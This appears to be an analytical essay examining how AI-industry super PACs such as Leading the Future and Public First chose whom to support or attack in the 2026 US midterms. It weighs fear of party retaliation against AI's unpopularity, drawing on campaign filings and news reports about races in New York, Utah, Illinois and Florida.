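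Public First presents a different problem for the prediction, because it faced the same Republican government and all three of its targets were Republicans. Two of them, Franzese and Cain, were in Republican primaries, where the network supported other candidates. The third, Evans, was in a close general election against a Democrat, Manny Rutinel. Super PACs of all kinds had spent $18.9 million on that race by October 20, according to Colorado Newsline's *Millions from Musk, Super-PACS in Colorado 8th District Race* (2026). Public First's $599,445 was small by comparison.

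Public First may well have more to lose among Democrats, whose votes it needs for AI rules, and each network may well spare the party it relies on. But the only evidence for this here is whom the networks attacked. If the risk of retaliation is inferred from those attacks, the same attacks can't also confirm a prediction about that risk. Confirming it would take separate evidence, such as a party leader who threatened a network or a donor who withdrew.

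Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that had spent modestly to support Bores, announced in October that it would oppose both Democrats and Republicans backed by the industry (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). This is consistent with the retaliation argument, since a group like this has less access to protect than a network that wants to work with both parties' leaders, and so has less reason to be selective about whom it opposes.

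*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November, which may soon change Leading the Future's incentives. If fear of retaliation guided its choice of targets, it should become more cautious about opposing Democrats, who will be better able to retaliate. If it opposes several more Democrats in 2028 and still no Republicans, a preference for Republicans will be the better explanation.

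### Friends in Republican primaries

The record best fits Prediction 3, that groups support friends but do not oppose enemies in the party whose retaliation would hurt them more. Leading the Future supported candidates in contested Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina early in the year. Fox News reported that it later supported three candidates in reliably Republican districts in Montana, Iowa and Georgia, all of whom faced primary challengers. President Trump had endorsed two of the three. The super PAC also spent $1.2 million supporting Julia Letlow in Louisiana's Senate race, where it was still buying advertising two days before her runoff.

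The network seems to have entered these Republican primaries in the least offensive way available. Spending for one candidate hurts the others, and their allies will notice, but an advertisement that praises a candidate is easier to forgive than one that attacks a fellow Republican. Support for a candidate the president has already endorsed is easier still to forgive.

But it behaved much the same way among Democrats, supporting 16 candidates and opposing only Bores. Its opposition to him is the only sign that it treated Republicans more gently.

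Supporting candidates also has benefits unrelated to retaliation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy among the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which spread fairly small sums over races that their candidates were bound to win. This rewards loyal politicians and improves the groups' record of victories. A network that copied this strategy would spend mostly on support even if no party ever retaliated.

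The network also generally favored Republicans, who received 64% of its support spending. Fairshake, the crypto network, likewise had Democrats as its best-known targets: Sherrod Brown, Katie Porter, and Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman it spent $2 million against, according to The Argument. Democrats held the White House and the Senate in 2024, so if fear of the governing party decided whom these networks attacked, their targets that year should have differed from those in 2026.

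Defenders of the retaliation argument can fairly answer that Fairshake attacked critics of crypto, and most of the prominent critics were Democrats. The same could be true of AI. To learn whether the AI super PACs had few Republican enemies or were afraid of making them, one would need a Republican who had led a strict frontier AI bill and then run for Congress against a serious opponent. Utah's Doug Fiefia had led such a bill, but he ran for the state Senate.

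### Did support spending hide attacks?

A super PAC can oppose a bill's sponsor less openly by spending to support a rival. In New York, Leading the Future instead attacked Bores by name and reported no spending in support of Lasher or Schlossberg.

Rogelberg told Kovacevich in late June that New York was the only election so far in which the two sides had fought each other. Jobs and Democracy PAC supported four Democrats besides Bores: Valerie Foushee, Colin Allred, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks. Think Big did not support a Democratic rival against any of them. In Oklahoma's Senate race, the two networks supported the same Republican, Kevin Hern. Transformer recorded $808,341 for him from Public First's Republican arm and $473,518 from American Mission.

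The most suspicious case was in Illinois, where super PACs spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had backed state AI rules. He still won the Democratic primary in the 7th district. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) covers his race and others. However, White attributes the money spent against Ford to the crypto groups. Think Big's Illinois spending went to candidates in other districts, with $1.4 million spent on Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean in the 8th.

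Crypto policy is the simpler explanation for the crypto money spent against Ford, and there is no sign in these records that AI was the reason. Still, someone who wanted to punish him for his position on AI could have done it through a crypto committee, because the crypto and AI networks both receive money from Andreessen Horowitz and both use Josh Vlasto's services.

A search of the most likely places found no hidden attack on a supporter of frontier AI rules. The search is weakest for Republicans. A complete search would compare each of the 33 Republicans the network supported with every primary rival, but rivals who have never served in a legislature may have no record on AI to check. It would also have to establish motive, since the network could support a candidate for many reasons besides who else is running.

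### What the federal record leaves out

State elections are the largest gap in this data. Transformer's tracker uses only filings with the Federal Election Commission, according to *About This Tracker*. But state legislators have written most of the frontier AI bills that became law, and many of them run again for state office. Andrew Gounardes, who led the RAISE Act in New York's Senate, does not appear in the federal spending described here, but outside groups could still have spent against him at the state level.

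*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that AI super PACs on both sides of the debate were putting money into state races by August. Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million on state races in Texas and Illinois by June and had another $65 million in two committees that were still dormant, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker that uses both state and federal filings.

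The federal filings can also be vague about where the money went. Campaign Legal Center (2026), an election law group, filed a complaint accusing American Mission and Think Big of concealing whom they were paying. It alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two corporations registered in Delaware on the same day, with mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). This makes it harder to find out who produced the advertisements, but it doesn't affect the count of whom the super PACs supported or opposed.

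The nonprofit Build American AI can run ads about AI policy in a sponsor's district without asking anyone to vote against the sponsor, and those ads would not count as independent expenditures. Public First Action, a nonprofit on the other side, had received $20 million from Anthropic and $30 million from undisclosed sources by June.

Republican sponsors may have the most to fear from Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit outside both networks that is backed by the White House adviser David Sacks. In April, it was planning to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It has much less reason than American Mission to worry about offending Republican leaders when it attacks a Republican, because it would be punishing lawmakers for defying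 their own president. It could also pressure lawmakers before an election by showing them a bad score.

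## What does a super PAC risk when it spends in both parties?

In October 2025, more than a month before Leading the Future reported its first election expense, the White House warned people not to fund it. An official told NBC News that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing, and that donors should "think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world". Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, had been press secretary to Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. The network had not consulted the White House before launching. Democrats needed only three more seats to win the House, so help for even a few Democratic candidates could matter.

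The official was objecting to help for Democrats. The case for cross-party sponsorship depends on a different risk, the backlash a group faces when it attacks a party's own members. But if a party punishes a group for helping the other side, the group may decide to work with one party only. It would then have little to lose by attacking the other party's sponsors.

The donors do not seem to have suffered for ignoring the warning. In April 2026, critics said the network had received over $50 million from leaders of OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. By the autumn, its four largest donors alone had given $75 million. The administration also wanted the same policy as the network. In 2025 it tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill with Leading the Future's support, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. The warning may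 have kept some donors away, which no filing would show. But in May 2026 the network and its nonprofit still planned to spend $140 million on the midterms, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*.

### A group for the president's allies

The president's allies also set up their own group, Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit led by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend $100 million promoting the administration's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reported that the group planned to support candidates who favored deregulation and oppose those who wanted stricter rules. A group loyal to one president has no Democratic allies to protect,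 so a Republican cosponsor would do little to shield a Democrat from it.

The $100 million never appeared. In June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that a search of federal and state records had found no election spending by the group. It had also bought no advertising on Meta or Google, and a video it had posted on YouTube had 15 views. On April 29, an officer of the nonprofit filed to dissolve it, then withdrew the filing 11 minutes later. The next day he closed Innovation Council PAC, a committee formed in October 2025 that listed the same website. A spokesperson said the group's spending plans had never involved that committee.

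Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, still found no donations from the group to other political committees by the election. It had moved into publicity and lobbying instead, sponsoring a policy event with Breitbart News in August and registering a lobbyist in the autumn. A Utah filing named three directors, two of them executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm founded by the White House adviser David Sacks. Craft said it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees could sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

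Even a nonprofit has to report the federal campaign ads it buys, and any super PAC it funds has to report the donation, so a large federal campaign would have appeared in those reports. The group may still have influenced some lawmakers by announcing that it would score them. But nobody learned in 2026 what a well-funded AI group with allies in only one party would do to the sponsors of frontier AI bills.

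### How Democrats responded to the network's support

The White House had distrusted the network for its Democratic staff. On the Democratic side, pressure fell mostly on the candidates the network supported. On April 15, 2026, 14 advocacy groups asked five House Democrats to reject its endorsement: Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. Tech Oversight Project, the lead organizer, published the letter as *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026). The groups distrusted the network because of its Republican money, calling its funders "Donald Trump's biggest backers," and argued that preemption would ban state laws that protect children and workers.

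Subramanyam, whose name is on the letter, cosponsored the FRONTIER Act three months later. He was one of only three cross-party sponsors who might still have faced a primary attack over their bill. Leading the Future had already endorsed him, so his safety can't be credited to his Republican partners on the bill. Only two sponsors remain, Lori Trahan and Scott Franklin, so there is even less evidence that cross-party sponsorship prevents attacks.

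In May, the network endorsed three more Democrats: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*. Hoyle was a strange choice for a group that wanted preemption, because she had called the White House's attempt at it "outrageous" and a "Big Tech backroom deal".

When Transformer asked Hoyle about the endorsement, she answered that "AI must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", and her spokesman said she had not sought the network's support. Soon after Transformer contacted Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle's office sent a new statement, which it revised several times. In the last version, she said the network had endorsed her because it was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation". Menendez's office did not reply to Transformer,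 and Torres' spokesman did not answer specific questions. Hoyle won her primary later that month.

Transformer wrote that Hoyle would have been the first candidate to publicly distance herself from the network's endorsement. If so, none of the five Democrats who got the April letter had done that by then. The letter seems to have made the network's support more awkward without persuading anyone to give it up. Incumbents in safe seats may have thought silence would hurt them less than a quarrel with a wealthy group.

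Other candidates did object to AI money. Paul Kendrick, who was running for the Illinois House, told the *Chicago Tribune* that he did not want help from a committee funded by Meta. In New York, Jack Schlossberg advertised that he took no money from AI super PACs, although Ron Conway, an OpenAI investor who also funds the Leading the Future network, had donated to his campaign. Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Scott Wiener in California were also criticized by their opponents for having the support of Public First, even though that group supports stricter rules.

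A later campaign, QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, asked politicians to pledge to reject money from Leading the Future (LTF). It listed more than 50 supporting organizations, including Indivisible and Sunrise, and its organizers wrote that there was "no higher priority than making LTF toxic". If they succeed, the network will find it harder to win Democratic allies, but it will also have fewer to lose when it attacks a Democrat.

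### Party arms and ads that leave out AI

Leading the Future tries to lower these risks by spending through separate arms for each party and saying little about AI. Brown reported for the Associated Press that AI and crypto super PACs' ads in the March Illinois primaries focused on fighting President Trump and only occasionally alluded to the groups' industries. Such an ad gives voters no reason to think about AI and lets the candidate avoid explaining who paid for it.

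The separate names can confuse even the candidates. Hoyle's spokesman said that, as far as her office knew, Leading the Future had spent nothing on her, but Think Big had reported spending $292,419. Transformer suggested the office might have missed the connection between the two groups.

Reporters and opponents did not miss it, and the spending became an issue in the Illinois primaries anyway. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee complained that corporate money was painting "corporate-backed candidates as fearless progressives". Think Big's two candidates there split their races, with Melissa Bean winning and Jesse Jackson Jr. losing. (Brown also reported about $1 million in spending against Jackson by Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm. The totals from Citation Needed and Transformer show no opposition to any Democrat by that network.)

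The disguise also carries a risk with Republicans. An ad that promises to fight Trump may reassure Democratic voters, but it is the kind of help for Democrats that the White House complained about.

Support from a super PAC's party arm in a primary can be used against the candidate in the general election. According to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help the Republican Laurie Buckhout win her primary in North Carolina's 1st district. In the general election, an ad attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC, and Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her. She lost to Don Davis, the Democratic incumbent.

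That ad appears in Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), which counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic advertising about "tech accountability", compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against large tech companies and counted broadly, including many ads about data centers, tax breaks or Trump's rich donors. The total does not show how many candidates were hurt by an AI super PAC's support.

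### Fairshake as a precedent

Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future took as its model, has dealt with both parties for longer. The crypto industry spent more than $130 million through super PACs in the 2024 general elections, according to NOTUS. Fairshake's committees spent about $10 million each to support two Democratic Senate candidates, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. They also spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. After Brown lost, Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

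If attacking a senior Democrat provoked severe retaliation, Democrats should have punished the industry in the next Congress. They had an early chance with the GENIUS Act, which the industry wanted. It set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. The Senate passed it 68 to 30 in June 2025, seven months after Brown's defeat, with 18 Democrats in favor. They included Gallego, Slotkin and Adam Schiff of California, who had benefited when Fairshake attacked his primary rival, Katie Porter. The House passed it 308 to 122 in July, with 102 Democrats in favor.

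The attack on Brown therefore did not lose the industry the Democratic votes it needed. It is harder to tell whether the attack won any. In May 2024, before the Ohio campaign, 71 House Democrats had already voted for a broader crypto bill called FIT21. The rise to 102 on the GENIUS Act might reflect fear, but that bill was narrower and may have been easier to support. Some Democrats wanted rules for stablecoins for their own reasons, and others owed the industry for its help. The 71 earlier votes may also partly reflect fear, because Fairshake had attacked Porter a few months before.

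Brown's colleagues also had little to gain by retaliating for a senator who had already lost. A failed attack is riskier for a super PAC because it leaves the target in office with a grudge, and several of the crypto groups' attacks failed in 2026. The table lists the groups' best-known campaigns against Democrats in both elections. The 2026 figures come from White, except the one for Robert Peters, which comes from the Associated Press.

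| Year | Democrat opposed | Race | Crypto spending, $ millions | Outcome for the Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Katie Porter | California Senate primary | 10 | Lost |
| 2024 | Jamaal Bowman | New York House primary | 2 | Lost |
| 2024 | Sherrod Brown | Ohio Senate | About 40 | Lost |
| 2026 | Juliana Stratton | Illinois Senate primary | 10.3 | Won the primary and the seat |
| 2026 | La Shawn Ford | Illinois House primary, 7th district | 2.5 | Won the primary and the seat |
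| 2026 | Robert Peters | Illinois House primary, 2nd district | More than 0.8 | Lost |
| 2026 | Oliver Gilbert | Florida House primary, 24th district | 2.1 | Won the primary and the seat |
| 2026 | Sherrod Brown | Ohio Senate special election | 64, including support for Jon Husted | Won |

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were likely or clear favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million supported losing candidates. She argues that much of its influence came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to fear it.

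The strategy failed less badly than the November results suggest. Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, so Brown might have won in Ohio with or without a backlash against crypto money. In competitive primaries, where a national swing between the parties matters less, $30.8 million of the industry's $48.5 million went to the winning side. But Stratton, Ford and Gilbert also won primaries in which the industry opposed them, and they and Brown will serve in a Congress that their own party controls. Whether these four try to punish the industry will be a better test of the risk of retaliation than the GENIUS Act was.

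Democrats considering help from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, could also reasonably wonder how long that help would last. The industry had helped elect Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat, in 2024. Two years later, after a new map made his district more Republican, crypto groups spent more than $200,000 to oppose him and support his Republican opponent, but he still won.

AI networks may not be able to repeat even Fairshake's success of 2024. Transformer pointed out that candidates could take crypto money that year with little criticism because few voters cared about crypto. AI has since risen faster among voters' priorities than any other issue tracked by the consultancy Blue Rose Research. On the eve of Bores' defeat, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that crypto's strategy doesn't work for AI, citing the support Bores had gained since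 the attack.

### The retreat from contested seats

In July 2026 Leading the Future had about $31 million available, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might lie ahead. By October 26 the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of the filings. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), citing *WIRED*, put the final figure at about $10 million, most of it in safe seats.

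The large exception was South Carolina's Senate race between Republican senator Darline Graham and Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Graham, while White puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff. The race was already a fight between the parties, with Trump attacking Andrews and a Republican super PAC spending $5 million, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* (2026).

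Andrews used the AI money against Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". An attack site with that name, Data Center Darline (2026), accused Graham of supporting tax breaks for data centers. Under the heading "Follow the money", it said that a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million on her. Andrews won. WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) reported that data centers had divided the candidates and were a local concern for some voters. Graham had said she supported data centers, so Andrews could have attacked her on the issue without the super PAC, but the spending gave Andrews an easily believable explanation for Graham's position.

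### Fear of the parties, or an unpopular product?

One explanation for the retreat is that the network feared angering a party. Supporting a candidate in a safe seat does not change which party wins, but in a contested seat it is also an attempt to take the seat from the other party, and a few such seats can decide which party controls Congress. A network that wants allies in both parties should therefore prefer primaries and safe seats, where Leading the Future spent most of its money.

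The other explanation is that AI had become so unpopular that the network's help was no longer worth much. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

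The timing suggests that the network held back because AI was unpopular more than because it feared retaliation. It had needed both parties since its launch, and the White House had warned it a year before the election, so neither fact explains why it held back in the autumn after building up cash through the summer. By then, public anger about AI had grown, and so had the chance that Democrats would win Congress. If the network had feared retaliation, the greater chance of a Democratic Congress would have made it more careful about opposing Democrats. But its largest general election campaign supported a Republican against a Democrat in a close Senate race.

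Fairshake also wants votes from both parties, but it entered contested general elections in 2026. Besides the Ohio race, it spent $13.5 million against an independent candidate for the Senate in Nebraska. This suggests that needing friends in both parties is not enough to keep a network out of close races. Fairshake had far more money than Leading the Future, which could explain part of the difference, but Leading the Future had more than enough money to enter several more House races and chose not to spend it.

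Unpopularity doesn't explain everything either. The network's October ads for candidates who favor data centers were an odd choice for a group trying to avoid the subject. The network may also have kept money for 2028, or concluded that it could buy more influence by supporting candidates who were sure to win. Cedar News' unsigned *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) described the network as losing donors and quoted an anonymous Democratic fundraiser who thought it was "trying to hide". The loss of donors might explain caution about the next election, but with $34 million in hand the network could still have paid for a larger campaign in this one.

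The two explanations also reinforce each other. A party risks little by punishing an unpopular donor, because attacking the donor wins votes. Few voters cared when Democrats campaigned against crypto money in 2024, but a campaign against AI money in 2026 could appeal to people worried about their electricity bills or jobs. Public opinion of AI therefore affects what a network risks in each party, regardless of what a bill's sponsors do.

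Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, but its political alliances had become harder to manage. A preemption law now has to pass a Democratic Congress and, until January 2029, needs either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The network supported many Democratic incumbents in safe seats, some of whom may be willing to help. But it also spent millions supporting the opponent of a Democrat who is now a senator. Public First has a similar problem. It spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but Marques then lost to Figures, a Democrat whose vote Public First will want for AI rules.

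## What happened to Republicans who backed AI rules?

Leading the Future reported no spending against Republicans in the 2026 federal elections, but the White House opposed Republicans who wanted rules for AI. Doug Fiefia, a first-term member of the Utah House, refused to drop his frontier AI bill when the administration pressed him to. The bill died in March 2026. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

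### How the Utah bill died

HB 286 would have required the largest AI developers to have plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children, and to report to the state every three months on the risks of using their models internally, according to the text from the Utah Legislature. If they discovered an incident that put lives in imminent danger, they would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another safety agency. Employees who reported dangers would have gained a right to sue.

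Fiefia, who once worked in sales at Google, argued for the bill largely as a way to protect children. In the House debate he described a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. In his announcement of the bill, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, he claimed 90% support among Utah voters and "overwhelming bipartisan momentum", though both of the bill's sponsors were Republicans.

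White House officials spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They offered no changes that would make it acceptable, and one reportedly said Fiefia could do nothing to make him happy. On February 12 the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. It calls the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no legal argument.

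Fiefia had some reason to expect gentler treatment. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, named only Colorado, and Axios reported that this had led people to expect challenges against Democratic states. The order also suggested that state child safety laws might be exempt, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Republican state lawmakers objected in a joint letter that officials were pressing colleagues "in Utah and other states to abandon legislation", but the bill still failed.

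HB 286 had cleared its House committee by 8 votes to 0. On the House floor, the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, which in Utah means setting a bill aside. The House never held a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said that lawmakers would keep studying the subject and that he understood the administration's concerns. (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) has it dying in the Senate, which it never reached.)

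A Democratic cosponsor would probably not have changed this outcome. Republicans control the Utah legislature, so Fiefia did not need Democratic votes, and Republican leaders shelved the bill under pressure from a Republican president. A Democrat's name on the bill would have given them no new reason to defy him and might even have made the bill easier to drop.

### Fiefia's primary against Dan McCay

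Instead of running for another term in the House, Fiefia challenged Senator Dan McCay in Senate District 18, so a defeat would have put him out of the legislature. In April, Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republicans for state legislatures, including McCay, the only one from Utah, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026). The network may have chosen McCay because he was running against Fiefia, but most of the 18 were sitting legislators, so it might have endorsed him whoever his opponent was.

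There is no sign that an AI group paid for attacks on Fiefia. Accounts of the primary by the Salt Lake Tribune, KUER and KSL mention neither AI advertising against him nor a White House effort to unseat him. In August, Austin Jenkins of Pluribus News listed eight states that received most of the AI money in state races, and Utah was not one of them. The question is still open because any money the network spent on McCay would appear in Utah's own campaign filings, which the main federal trackers leave out. Such spending would matter for the retaliation argument because it would mean that Leading the Future had opposed a Republican sponsor after all.

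Fiefia won by 7,038 votes to 3,088, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). He had made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money" a campaign issue, Axios reported, and he promised to keep working on AI in the Senate.

Few of the people who explained the result mentioned AI, so voters may not have been rewarding Fiefia for standing up to the White House. In Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay blamed the price of gas and groceries, as well as his own bill to extend about $1 billion in subsidies for professional hockey in downtown Salt Lake City, which his suburban constituents disliked. A lobbyist thought McCay had lost conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. Fiefia said that voters had talked to him most about affordability, growth and protecting children online. HB 286 did include child protection,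 but separately from its provisions on catastrophic risks.

Fiefia was also a strong candidate. In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, political scientist Damon Cann said Fiefia already represented part of the Senate district in the House and was popular there. Consultant Taylor Morgan said Fiefia had worked harder than any state Senate candidate he had seen in a long time.

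Voters were also in a mood to remove incumbents. Stuart Adams, the Senate president, lost his primary the same night after helping to approve a huge data center in Box Elder County, and a third Republican legislator also lost. Leah Murray, a political scientist quoted in KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers*, saw "a real anti-incumbency wave", while Morgan thought McCay had just met a very good challenger. Either explanation could account for Fiefia's win without his AI bill. He won by 39 points, so he could have lost many votes over the White House's opposition and still come out ahead. The primary therefore shows that a Republican could defy the administration on AI and win, but not whether doing so helped or hurt him.

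### Celeste Maloy and the unidentified attacker

Celeste Maloy, who represents much of Utah in Congress, opposed the administration on preemption but did not sponsor a frontier AI bill. In a debate on June 16, she said she had "worked hard" against proposals, driven by the White House adviser David Sacks, to stop states from imposing most AI rules, according to Deseret News (2026). She also stayed on good terms with the administration. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* reported that she acted as a broker between Utah's lawmakers and the White House after HB 286 failed.

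Maloy's opponent in the Republican primary was Phil Lyman, a former state representative who wanted the government to stay out of AI development. Michigan Public's *As Republican Party looks to future without Trump in office* (2026) described Maloy as the establishment candidate and Lyman as aligned with the "America First" wing of the party.

Maloy's largest outside supporter was Defending Our Values, the Republican arm of Public First. Its leader, Chris Stewart, employed her as chief legal counsel when he was in Congress, and she ran for his seat when he resigned. The group had spent $920,548 supporting her by June 9, according to its filing (Defending Our Values PAC, 2026). ArcaMax reported a slightly later total and both candidates' fundraising. A conservation group also ran ads supporting her (Cama, 2026).

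| Source of money | Side | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloy's campaign | For Maloy | About $1.2 million raised | ArcaMax |
| Defending Our Values | For Maloy | $963,000 by June 11 | ArcaMax |
| American Conservation Coalition's committee | For Maloy | More than $155,000 | Cama |
| Keeping America Strong PAC | Against Maloy | $300,000 | Deseret News |
| Lyman's campaign | Against Maloy | $39,000 raised | ArcaMax |

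The $300,000 arrived on June 15, eight days before the vote, and paid for mail, radio and digital advertising. It was more than seven times what Lyman had raised. The group's website showed an entirely AI-generated deepfake video of Maloy.

Deseret News called the group "mysterious" and named no donors. ProPublica's *Keeping America Strong Pac Independent Expenditures* (2024) lists a committee called Keeping America Strong PAC, but it may not be the same group. That committee spent only $77,956 in the 2024 elections, mostly to support a Republican House candidate in Washington state. It is therefore still unknown who paid for the attack on Maloy. An AI investor might have funded it because they preferred Lyman's views on regulation, but so might someone who cared about federal spending or disliked Maloy for other reasons. We can't count the $300,000 as AI money or conclude that no AI donor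 ever attacked a Republican who resisted preemption.

Maloy won by 67,135 votes to 35,034. In 2024, before either AI network existed, she had survived a primary by fewer than 200 votes. The super PAC's help is only one of several differences between the two races. A court had ordered a new map, and 60% of the voters in her district were new to her, according to Deseret News. Lyman had lost races for governor and state party chairman in the meantime, and Morgan said his power had "evaporated". President Trump endorsed Maloy six days before the vote (KSL NewsRadio, *Trump endorses Republican incumbents ahead of Utah's congressional primaries*, 2026), even though she had resisted his administration's AI policy.

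Leading the Future was active in Utah that month, spending more than $1 million to support Ben McAdams in the Democratic primary in the neighboring 1st district, but it stayed out of Maloy's race. This fits the idea that the network avoided angering Republicans. But Maloy was also a well-funded incumbent with a weak opponent, so a group that cared only about winning would have stayed out of her race too.

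### Both networks support the same man in Florida

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an "AI bill of rights" with protections for consumers. He was finishing his second term and could not run again, so nobody could have punished him for the bill at the next election, but the legislature still did not pass it in 2026.

Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* reported that Leading the Future was putting $5 million toward Byron Donalds' run for governor of Florida. The network had moved $3 million to a Florida committee by the end of March, Axios reported, so at least part of the money was in place early. Donalds, a Republican congressman, was running to succeed Ron DeSantis, but Axios described him as running "against incumbent Gov. Ron DeSantis". Some coverage therefore made this look like a contest between DeSantis and the AI industry.

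Leading the Future had promised a large sum to Donalds, who then moved toward the other side on the group's top issue. By August, he had signaled support for DeSantis's AI bill and announced a federal bill to regulate data centers. According to Jenkins, Public First was running ads for him that cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

Donalds was already the frontrunner, which may explain why the money influenced him so little. A candidate who expects to win can accept a group's help without adopting its views, particularly if the group is reluctant to attack Republicans who disappoint it. He may also have thought that AI rules were popular with Florida Republicans. Neither his case nor DeSantis's shows what happens to Republicans who sponsor frontier AI bills, since the Florida proposals dealt mainly with consumers and data centers.

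### Does friendly money protect Republicans better than a cosponsor?

In July, Public First Action said it would spend $15 million to support about a dozen Republican members of Congress who favored what it called "AI security and accountability". That would average about $1.25 million per member, somewhat more than Maloy received. The group seemed able to afford it. It said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic had by then given $40 million, twice its original donation.

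By December 1, the network's committees had reported spending only $7.0 million to support Republicans over the whole election, including what they spent before July. More than half of the planned $15 million must therefore have gone unspent or paid for something else, such as issue advertising by the nonprofit.

In theory, advertising by allies has an advantage over a cosponsor from the other party. A Democratic cosponsor protects a Republican only if Democrats would retaliate for an attack on him, which they have little reason to do. Advertising by allies forces the attacker to spend more for the same chance of success. In the earlier worked example, attacking a sponsor from the less protected party brought a net gain of $3 million. An ally who forced the attacker to spend $3 million more would remove that gain, whatever either party thought of the attack.

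But the money can deter an attack only if the attacker expects it beforehand. Public First began supporting Bores two months after Leading the Future's first reported expense against him, too late to deter the attack. Its announcement about Republicans came in July, after Texas, Indiana, California and Utah had held their primaries, which were the most dangerous elections of the year for members in safe seats.

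The help can also give an opponent something to attack. Lyman said that Defending Our Values was "buying your steak dinner" and accused Stewart of trying to run his old office while lobbying it. The timing was also bad for Maloy, because Anthropic was in an open fight with the president. On June 12, the company suspended its newest models after the administration barred foreigners from using them. Trump still endorsed Maloy five days later, despite her connection to Anthropic.

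Public First's advertisements seem designed to reduce this risk by presenting Republicans as allies of the president. Wieder of the *Los Angeles Times* described one for Maloy that quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". An early ad in Tennessee praised Marsha Blackburn for the TRUMP America AI Act, a bill to write the president's call for a national AI framework into law. Another, for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, was about keeping AI chips from foreign adversaries.

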